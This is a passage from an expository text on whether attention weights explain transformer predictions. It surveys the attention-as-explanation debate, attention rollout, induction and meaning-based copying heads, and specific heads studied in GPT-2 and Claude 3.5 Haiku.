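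Removing only the top sentence changed the answer in about 8 to 12 percent of texts, while removing only the random one changed it in about 1 to 3 percent. Attention therefore contains some information about importance. But in 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither removal changed the answer. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would identify the topic.

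Serrano and Smith allowed for redundancy by removing items one after another until the answer changed. If a ranking reflects importance, removing items in that order should change the answer after few removals. Ranking by attention usually required fewer removals than a random order, but often more than ranking by gradient. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking required fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the texts.

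Attention did better when the model mixed words together less. In models that combined each word only with its close neighbours, the answer changed after fewer removals. In models without any mixing, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. These results, like those from Jain and Wallace's simpler models, support the view that a weight is a fair guide to a vector's importance when the vector stands for one word.

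### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that no model produced Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights. A trained classifier computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed that computation and chose new weights separately for each text. The average film review in their data has 179 words, so they could adjust 179 weights to keep one output unchanged. They were almost guaranteed to succeed, and their success did not show that a model could have learned to produce such weights.

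Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all. When they forced the attention weights to be equal, performance on the two news and newsgroup tasks hardly fell. They dropped those tasks because, in their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also retrained the same model from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those patients less surprising.

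A fairer adversary is a complete model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained one to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

A larger λ gives a greater reward for weights that differ from the original model's. On all four remaining tasks, they found models that performed about as well as the original with clearly different weights, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had produced for individual texts. This partly confirms the original criticism, since whole models can reach nearly the same answers with different attention.

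Their last test asked whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simpler network that sees each word in isolation, and forced it to use a fixed set of weights. The results are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect classifier:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
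| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself. The original weights therefore emphasize words that are informative about the answer, rather than arbitrary ones. The network did much worse with the adversarial weights than with the original ones on three of the four tasks.

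However, this test does not show that the original weights explain the original model. A word can indicate whether a review is positive even if a particular model did not rely on it. The adversarial weights may also fail for a reason unrelated to explanation. If the adversarial model has moved information from "waste" to the vector at "was", attending to "was" makes sense for that model but does not help a network that receives only the isolated word. The results are good evidence that ordinary training produces weights meaningfully related to the words, but weaker evidence about why the model gave its answer.

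### Plausible and faithful explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a model's answer depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it gives the judge unwarranted confidence.

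Asking people whether an explanation looks right tests only its plausibility. An explanation can also improve its users' performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

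A heat map with "waste" in the darkest colour is plausible because a reader would underline the same word. It is faithful only if the weights reflect what caused the model's answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace part of the dispute to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assume that similar decisions on similar inputs should have similar explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second assumption seems doubtful. If two models can reach the same answers through different reasoning, an adversarial model with different attention weights may reason differently, and each model's weights could faithfully explain that model's answers.

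Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is unrealistic to demand complete faithfulness, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out and someone will find a counterexample. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. The evidence from 2019 fits this approach well. Attention was a reasonable guide when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes and when there was little mixing before the attention layer, but a poor one in many other cases.

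### Mixing in transformers

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that shuffling the attention weights substantially harmed transformers' performance but hardly affected recurrent classifiers that read a single text. Attention is a transformer's only way to move information between positions, whereas recurrent classifiers can often do without it because the recurrent network also carries information between words. The weights therefore matter to what a transformer does, but it is harder to say which words they make important.

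One difficulty is that the problem in the worked example also occurs on a larger scale. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a text has sufficiently more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries, infinitely many sets of weights can give exactly the same output. In BERT, those vectors have 64 entries. For a text of 128 tokens, the alternative weights must reproduce 64 numbers and add up to 1, which leaves at least 63 independent ways to change them. The changes may have to be tiny if the head gives almost all its attention to one token. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because the head's queries and keys produce one particular set of weights, and the proof doesn't show that they could produce the others.

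Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. Doing so removed the middle-layer peak in BERT's attention to separators, as expected if those separators are sinks. The corrected weights can be negative, so they are no longer shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different correction that keeps the weights as shares.

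Mixing is the more serious difficulty. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to measure how much each token contributes to the vector at its own position in BERT. The median contribution was 30.6 percent after the first layer and 10.7 percent after the last, where some other token contributed more at 30 percent of positions. When a late head attends to the position of "pasta", it therefore attends to a mixture of the whole sentence. Even so, a simple probe could identify the original token at 93 percent of positions in the last layer.

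The poetry head in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how mixing information between token positions affects an attention heat map. For "gleam", the map would highlight the line break that carries the sound of "dream", but not "dream" itself.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect of mixing in a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the correct answer depends on "key". The researchers replaced each word in turn with a blank, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared this with attention from the position that produces the answer. These are the average rank correlations:

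| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Attention is a good guide in the first layer, where each vector still stands for one word, and nearly useless in the middle layers. Rollout, one of two corrections that Abnar and Zuidema propose, follows the weights back through all the layers. It assumes that each layer keeps half of the vector at a position and takes the other half from attention:

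rollout = Aₗ · … · A₂ · A₁, where A = ½ (attention weights) + ½ (identity matrix)

Suppose "cabinets" attends only to "key" in layer 1, and the answer position attends only to "cabinets" in layer 2. The answer position's weight on "key" in layer 2 is then zero. Under rollout, however, the vector at "cabinets" is already half "key" after layer 1, so the answer position receives a quarter from "key", a quarter from "cabinets" and half from itself.

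Rollout still ignores what the values contain and what the feed-forward networks do. How much it helps also depends on the model. In a larger transformer that classified the sentiment of film reviews, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with gradients only from 0.09 to 0.13. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that someone who wants to know which input words mattered should use a method designed to measure that, such as gradients, and has no compelling reason to use attention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists rollout as one of two standard methods for transformers. The other, relevance propagation, traces the answer's score back through both the attention and the feed-forward layers.

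### From reading weights to intervening on heads

Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention mechanisms, warns against treating visible weights as a faithful causal explanation, and recent experiments mostly support this warning. The older view survives in introductory texts such as *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), which lists as an advantage that the weights show which positions a model treats as relevant.

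*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why models sometimes use a word after an instruction not to. The share of attention on "do not" was 0.006 whether the model obeyed or failed, and the share on the forbidden word was 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. These figures don't support the explanation that models fail because they overlook "do not" and attend to the forbidden word. However, they are averages over many heads, so a single head could still behave differently in the two cases.

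Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation, which raised the attention these tokens received by 16 to 24 percent. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a small Llama model, and may have become worse in a larger one. They conclude that these tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive. The experiment does not establish this in general, because it changed every head in the same way. They also confirmed the increase in attention only at short distances, while some of the null results concern longer ones.

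Attention weights can still help predict which parts of an input matter to a model's output. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses them to estimate how much a model's text would change without a given region of an image. The reasoning is that a larger weight lets more information through from the region, so removing the region should tend to have a larger effect. The paper treats attention as one clue and judges it by the effect of removal. Serrano and Smith's removal test also still serves as a standard. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) judges explanations of a model's written reasoning by removing the earlier steps they identify as most important and measuring how much less probable the later steps become.

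Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe a broader move from looking at attention patterns to removing or altering heads. They say visualisation is useful for suggesting hypotheses, but only intervention can show which heads drive the model's behaviour. They acknowledge that redundancy between heads complicates the results.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) illustrates how little this approach depends on attention weights. It first measures how far each head's output pushes the model towards one of two possible answers:

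push of head i = vᵢ · (u₊ − u₋)

Here vᵢ is what the head adds at the last position, and u₊ and u₋ are the vectors the model uses to score the two answers. The study ranks heads by how much this push changes when the evidence in the prompt changes, so a head whose push stays the same ranks low. The change can be large for a head that spreads its attention widely and small for one that attends to a single word. The study then tests the highest-ranked heads with both zero ablation and patching with averages from prompts with the opposite evidence. It uses both because patching can change the answer even when other components make up for the heads' removal.

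Removing a head shows whether the model depends on it, but not whether the model depends on that head attending to a particular word. Testing this requires changing the attention weights while leaving the rest of the head intact. Hanna and Ameisen did this in Qwen-3, and the model's rhymes began to fail when they redirected five heads away from the end of a line. Their result supports a claim about attention to one place, in chosen heads, for one task. Anyone who uses a heat map to explain a model's answer makes a similar claim about every word in the text without such a test.

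## Heads that copy, from repeated words to repeated ideas

Attention patterns come closest to explaining a prediction in induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once and the text reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in small models and call them an object lesson in reading attention patterns. The pattern shows which token the head copied, but not the earlier head that made the match possible.

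### How an earlier head prepares the match

Suppose a model reads "Mrs Dursley thanked Mrs" and treats each word as one token. Two heads in different layers complete the name:

1. In an early layer, a head attends from every position to the one before it and passes on which token is there. The vector at "Dursley" now also contains the information that the previous token was "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Mrs" represents the current token, while its keys represent the token before each position. The query therefore matches the key at "Dursley".
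3. The induction head's OV circuit raises the probability of the token it attends to, which is "Dursley".

| Token | Mrs | Dursley | thanked | Mrs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, from the early head | none | Mrs | Dursley | thanked |
| Matches the current "Mrs" | no | yes | no | no |

In terms of feature pairs, P(current token is X, previous token was X) is large for every token X. The head copies the token at the attended position, but that token hardly affects the attention score.

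This takes two layers because a head computes each score from the vectors at just two positions. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that before any attention, the vector at "Dursley" contains nothing about "Mrs", so the two positions share no information. One-layer models copy more crudely. In the one that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, but they attended to earlier tokens that often follow the current one in the training text. Such a head might copy "Dursley" after "Mrs" because surnames usually follow "Mrs", whereas an induction head would copy "teapot" just as readily if "Mrs teapot" had appeared before.

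Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report signs that some heads in GPT-2 produce the same behaviour by using positions instead. An early head finds the previous "Mrs" and passes on that word's position, and a later head attends to the position right after it.

### Random tokens and a sudden change in training

Ordinary text can't show that a head follows this procedure, since a head that had merely learned common word pairs would often attend to the same tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore gave their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the tokens that came next in the earlier copies. Olsson and colleagues made this test part of the definition of an induction head. For a random sequence of s tokens that appears twice, a common form of the score is

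prefix-matching score = (1/(s − 1)) Σᵢ a(s + i, i + 1), for i from 1 to s − 1

where a(s + i, i + 1) is the attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, against about 0.01 for a head that attends at random.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research and his colleagues tested the explanation more directly, in a comment that Olsson's team published with their paper. They replaced the attention patterns in two-layer models with patterns computed from the rule. For the early head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the performance that the model lost without the head. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65 percent. Matching two preceding tokens as well as one added another 10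 points, which left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes later. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the ability improved abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The typical probability of the correct token at the 500th position rose from less than 1.2 times that at the 50th to about 1.5 times. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little of the ability.

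The predictions changed as expected from the copying rule. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing the recurring name "The Dursleys". They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

To go beyond coincidence in time, the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key before it:

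k′ⱼ = g kⱼ + (1 − g) kⱼ₋₁

The head learns g, a number between 0 and 1. With this change, even one-layer models acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The researchers also removed heads one at a time. Induction heads accounted for almost all of the measured in-context learning in small models without feed-forward layers. The researchers did not run this test on their largest models, and they acknowledge that some other change could explain the timing. For example, models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would allow many mechanisms to form at once.

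### Copying is only part of learning from examples

The comparison of the 50th and 500th tokens measures every benefit of earlier text, including plain repetition. Many people use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy because the word hasn't appeared.

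*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models. Function vector heads carry a representation of the task. If researchers shuffle the answers in the examples and then insert such a head's average output from correct examples, the model becomes more likely to answer correctly. Removing these heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with examples. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the best function vector heads reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing random heads. On the 2022 measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models. Earlier studies apparently gave induction heads too much credit, partly because of the measure they used and partly because some heads do both jobs.

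However, many function vector heads had started out as induction heads during training, so copying might still be a necessary step towards learning from examples. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a model with a billion parameters under reduced pressure to copy. Whenever a pair of tokens had already occurred in the text, the model's prediction of the second token in the repeated pair did not count towards its training. This left out 31.7 percent of the tokens. They compared the model with an ordinary one on 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying:

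| | Ordinary training | Training that discourages copying |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the correct answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A third model, whose training ignored the same number of tokens at random, copied almost as well as the ordinary one (93.5 percent at step 5,000), so the loss of copying came from which tokens the training ignored. The model that rarely copied still learned from examples, and began to do so at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. This is good evidence against the stronger claim of 2022, though some ability to copy remained and both models had low accuracy on the tasks.

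In the model that rarely copied, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model. Their attention patterns looked like induction, but their OV circuits suppressed the token.

Other experiments also suggest that models develop induction heads to the extent that they need them. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a built-in copying component copied random sequences better than ordinary models but contained only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the single strongest induction head from small models harmed copying significantly in three of them, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family, and removing the feed-forward block in the same layer had a comparable or larger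 effect. Redundancy could explain the weak results, since other induction heads remained.

### From identical tokens to related meanings

The induction rule requires only that two tokens be the same. If earlier layers represent related words by similar vectors, the same kind of matching can also find related words. Olsson and colleagues found examples in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head copied repeated random tokens and also followed translations between English, French and German, attending to the word whose translation should come next even when the word order differed.

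Another head worked on lists such as "March snake: 0", "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. The head put about 65 percent of its attention from the colon on a new line on the correct positions in earlier lines of the same type. With four types, an even spread over earlier lines would give around 25 percent. The head often put little attention on lines that shared a word with the new one but had the wrong pattern, so matching single words does not explain the result.

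Some copying heads carry whole words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for these heads using multi-token words such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched the output of each head at the position just before "w". A head that copies one token at a time should raise the probability of "w". A head that also raises the probability of "ax", the token after "w", probably carries the whole word. The heads that did so tended to attend to the last token of a word, where models often gather its meaning. No head had even a third as large an effect on the second token of a random sequence, so these heads do more than copy several tokens in a row.

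In Llama 2 7B, removing the heads that copy single tokens made the model fail at copying nonsense, but it could still translate lists of words and give synonyms. Removing the heads that copy whole words had the reverse effect. With 32 of the single-token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. It changed "borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb" to "borrowing from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light".

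The whole-word heads seem to pass on information that is largely independent of language. When Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of about 80 of these heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model gave the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. They compare the two kinds of copying to two routes that psychologists propose for reading, one through letters and sounds and one directly to meaning. They cite a patient with a brain injury who read "canary" as "parrot". The resemblance is striking, but similar errors can come from different processes.

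Luger and colleagues found the same progression from literal to loose copying in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Induction heads in early layers often matched identical tokens, while some in the middle layers matched words across languages, opposites, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Others matched positions in lists. At the first item of a second list, such a head can attend to what followed the first item of an earlier list. The usual induction score misses these matches because it counts only identical tokens. The poetry head belongs to this group. Only its QK circuit matched loosely, and its OV circuit copied as literally as that of any induction head.

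Heads can also change a meaning as they copy it. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand" ("large") when given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is". Kamath and colleagues traced the step from "small" to "large" to a limited group of heads. When they weakened features for "opposite" on the query side, the model began to predict "petit" ("small") or words with a similar meaning, such as "faible" ("weak").

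### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

The most detailed account of matching by meaning comes from Kamath and colleagues, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". A literal induction head could do this by matching the second "Aunt" with the first. They used QK attribution to find out which features the heads actually matched.

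The early step already depends on categories of words. The heads that carry information from "Aunt" to "Sally" get most of their attention score from pairing a "first name" feature at "Sally" with a feature for titles before names at "Aunt". In the simplest induction circuit, the early head would attend to the previous token whatever that token was. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position out of their analysis, so position may contribute too.

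At the second "Aunt", the later heads attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. To test the second reason, the researchers weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where the heads used it to compute attention. The model stopped copying "Sally" but still predicted generic names for an aunt.

This is strong evidence that a category people also use guides the copying in this sentence, because "Sally" was still in the text and the OV circuit could still have copied it. However, steering a feature to negative values can push attention lower than the feature's absence would, which may be why the general preference for names didn't preserve the copying. It is also unclear whether the heads can tell aunts from uncles, since the feature covers both. A text that mentions Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob would test this.

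A longer name shows how heads combine literal and looser matches. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Two pairs of features contribute separately to the attention score:

| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | strong | weak |
| Query: name of aunt or uncle | weak | strong |

The first match is ordinary induction and the second depends on meaning. Because the softmax applies an exponential to their sum, a token that satisfies both has a large advantage. Suppose each match adds 2 to the score, and the text also mentions Mary Poppins and Aunt Jane, along with ten tokens that score 0. "Sue" then scores 4, while "Poppins" and "Jane" score 2 each:

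| | Sue | Poppins | Jane | Ten other tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(score) | 54.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 10 |
| Attention weight | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Adding two preferences thus comes close to requiring both. Kamath and colleagues saw several other pairs contributing in the real model, so this two-part explanation is a considerable simplification.

### Readable rules from GPT-2

A person can state the literal induction rule in one sentence and follow it on a page in an unknown alphabet, because it depends on whether two symbols are the same and not on grammar or meaning. Being able to understand and follow the rule doesn't show that people read this way. Whether human memory works similarly is a separate question.

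*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* searches for readable rules in GPT-2 small without assuming that they will match human categories. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head, then described when each of the resulting features is active. They looked for three kinds of rule:

- **Promotion:** one feature is active at "then" if "If" came earlier.
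- **Suppression:** another is active at the "com" of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears.
- **Counting:** a third tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times.

To find promotion rules for a feature, the researchers took the 100 earlier items that would promote it most if the head attended to them. For each earlier item, they took the 100 current items that would attend to it most. They then ranked the 10,000 pairs. One version ranked them by how strongly each pair affected the feature on a small set of texts.

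About 100 promotion rules were enough to describe most of the features well, though the descriptions were worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that didn't activate it at all, so a rule that was too broad could still do well. A long list of rules can also miss a simple principle. Expressing induction as promotion rules for single tokens would take a rule for every pair of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, or about 2.5 billion rules.

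The suppression rule for "twitter" comes from competition for attention. The numbers for two possible earlier tokens were:

| Earlier token | Attention score from "com" | Effect on the feature if attended to |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

"Twitter" has almost no direct effect on the feature, but it weakens the feature by drawing attention away from "://", much as an attention sink would. Over a quarter of the features in the first layer had a competitor of this kind. When the researchers added such words to the start of texts, the features became less active, and adding more copies increased the effect.

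Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the "com" feature would probably label it "web addresses" and miss the exception. The full rule, including the exception, is easy to understand, but few readers would have any reason to divide web addresses that way.

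## What heads in a large model do across ordinary text

As the "com" feature in GPT-2 showed, a label based on a few striking texts can miss part of a rule. The same can happen with attention heads in large models, because researchers usually discover a head on a handful of prompts and name it after what it does there. Anthropic's researchers have studied several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku both on single prompts and across many texts. Kamath and colleagues found heads by tracing the model's answers to single questions. Luger and colleagues then studied heads, including some that earlier work had named after one task, across a large sample of text.

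### Heads that check whether a statement fits

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question says "red" instead. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first, then compare it with the colour in the question. They found no clear evidence that it does. Instead, two sets of heads compare the words directly, attending from the colour back to "banana":

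| | "yellow" | "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | attend to "banana" | attend much less |
| Discordance heads | attend much less | attend to "banana" |
| Feature that becomes active | plausible properties of things | discordant statements |

QK attribution shows why. In the concordance heads, pairing a "yellow" feature in the query with "banana" features in the key raises the attention score, while pairing "red" with "banana" lowers it. In the discordance heads, these effects are reversed. Both sets of heads attend to the same word, so the answer depends on which heads attend to it. A heat map averaged over all heads could easily hide this difference.

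To test this, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, but only in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also change the answer, though turning a "No" into a "Yes" took more scaling than the reverse. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from its size alone.

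The same heads respond to arithmetic. When the question is whether 18 + 5 = 23, the concordance heads attend from "23" to "5". If "6" replaces "5", the discordance heads attend to it instead. The query contains a feature for numbers separated by intervals of five, so the model seems to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart without first adding 18 and 5.

The heads' weights also show signs of a more general mechanism. The eigenvalues of the matrix that combines queries and keys tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. Positive eigenvalues raise the attention score between positions with similar vectors, and negative ones lower it. If the vector for "banana" includes some information about its usual colour, this simple comparison could work for many kinds of statement.

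This is good causal evidence for a few questions, but it doesn't show what the heads compare. "Banana" and "yellow" often occur together in text, so a head that measured association would behave much like one that checked facts. Questions that pair strongly associated words in a false claim, such as whether an unripe banana is yellow, would help distinguish the two. If the concordance heads attended just as strongly on those questions, they would be tracking association, and any correction would have to come from elsewhere in the model. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know which kinds of properties these heads can check.

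### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. A fairly small group of heads attended to option B because a "correct answer" feature was active there. Part of the attention score came from a constant on the query side, which makes these heads attend more to correct answers in any context. Another part came from features that are active when the model has to choose an option.

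The researchers then weakened the "correct answer" feature at (B) and added it at a wrong option, which changed the model's answer. They could not fully explain what activated the feature at "1945". Its activation seems to depend on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but much of the relevant information was in the part of the model's vectors that the features did not capture.

Luger and colleagues looked up the texts that most activated one head that could naturally be called an "answer selection" head. These included a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case, the head's OV circuit copied what was stored at the attended position, and its QK circuit paired a feature for "the model has marked this as relevant" with a feature for "about to produce content of that kind".

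The head could be doing one job in these examples or several similar ones. The features involved were entirely different, and the multiple-choice query feature was never active together with the sentiment key feature. To test whether the head groups such features together, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that landed close to it. Most of the closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other contexts. These features were nearly at right angles to each other in the model's own vectors, so the grouping comes from this head.

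That is decent evidence for a shared category, and Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single function. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no exact description to test. Almost any useful attention could be called "relevant" after the fact. A better description would predict which positions the head attends to in a text nobody had examined.

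### One head with three jobs

An earlier study at Anthropic had named another head after its role in measuring the width of lines. At a line break, the head attends to the previous line break, and heads in the layer before it help by counting characters. Luger and colleagues found that it does two other things as well:

| Behaviour | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring lines | a line break | the previous line break |
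| Joining split words | "ability" | "interpret" |
| Joining split years | "776" | "1" |

The last two behaviours exist because of the tokeniser, which splits "interpretability" into two tokens and "1776" into "1" and "776". When the researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the axes on which they varied most, all three behaviours formed separate groups. This suggests that the last two are not a single rule for joining the parts of a split item. The three behaviours also accounted for most of the examples the researchers looked at.

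When the researchers put each year from 1000 to 1999 into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this cutoff. The attributions had suggested that the head covers the whole range, because they paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed, and the tokeniser splits all of these years in the same way. "Years" is still a useful label, but it also includes years after 1986.

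A head with several unrelated jobs may seem to be a case of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over a combination of neurons. In feed-forward layers, neurons with several unrelated jobs do occur alongside superposition. A feed-forward neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its level of activity and adds the result to the representation at the current position. If it is equally active for cat faces and for the fronts of cars, it adds exactly the same vector for both, so later layers need other neurons to tell them apart.

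A head can add vectors in many directions. Suppose it adds (2, 0) when it joins a year and (0, 2) when it joins a word. A later layer can then detect years from the first number and words from the second, without using any other head's output. Such a head is polysemantic without superposition. Luger and colleagues do not know whether this is true of the line-width head, since other heads may also contribute to its three jobs. They propose testing this directly by building three separate heads with one job each and checking whether together they reproduce the original.

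Superposition in attention would mean that one behaviour is spread over several heads, none of which makes sense alone. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report what they call significant evidence for it from preliminary work on an 18-layer model. They trained a substitute for an attention layer in which each feature moves between positions using a learned mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they limited each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that mixtures of heads describe a layer better, but not that any particular behaviour requires a mixture. Luger and colleagues, several of whom worked on that study, suspect that such superposition exists but know of no confirmed example in a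 real language model.

### The city that does not belong

A fourth head attends mostly between places, people and teams, but the relation between them was hard to see. In one text, Luger and colleagues saw it attend to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for playing for. They wrote their own sentences to test whether the head avoids the obvious match. From "Madrid", it attended to Messi rather than Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

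They then generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in a certain country when one of them is foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. By chance, this would happen in about 20 percent.

The head achieves this by avoiding the cities that belong. Luger and colleagues measured the similarity between vectors for countries and cities, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction:

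| | Country and its own cities | Country and foreign cities |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 0.17 | not given |
| The head's queries and keys | −0.47 | 0.01 |

The model represents a country and its cities as somewhat alike, but the head's matrices reverse the sign of that similarity, so matching cities get negative scores. Foreign cities score close to zero. Suppose the four matching cities each score −2 and the foreign city scores 0. Their exponentials are 0.135 each and 1, so the foreign city gets about 65 percent of the attention that the five receive, even though nothing in its key marks it as foreign. The researchers call this "same-set suppression".

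This measurement used separate sentences about single countries and cities, so the foreign city's position in the list can't explain the result. Together with the 185 sentences, it is strong evidence that the head uses the relation between a country and its cities. The discordance heads show a similar reversal, in which a good match lowers the score. Jermyn and colleagues also mention a feature in their model that attends to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s, though it could work quite differently.

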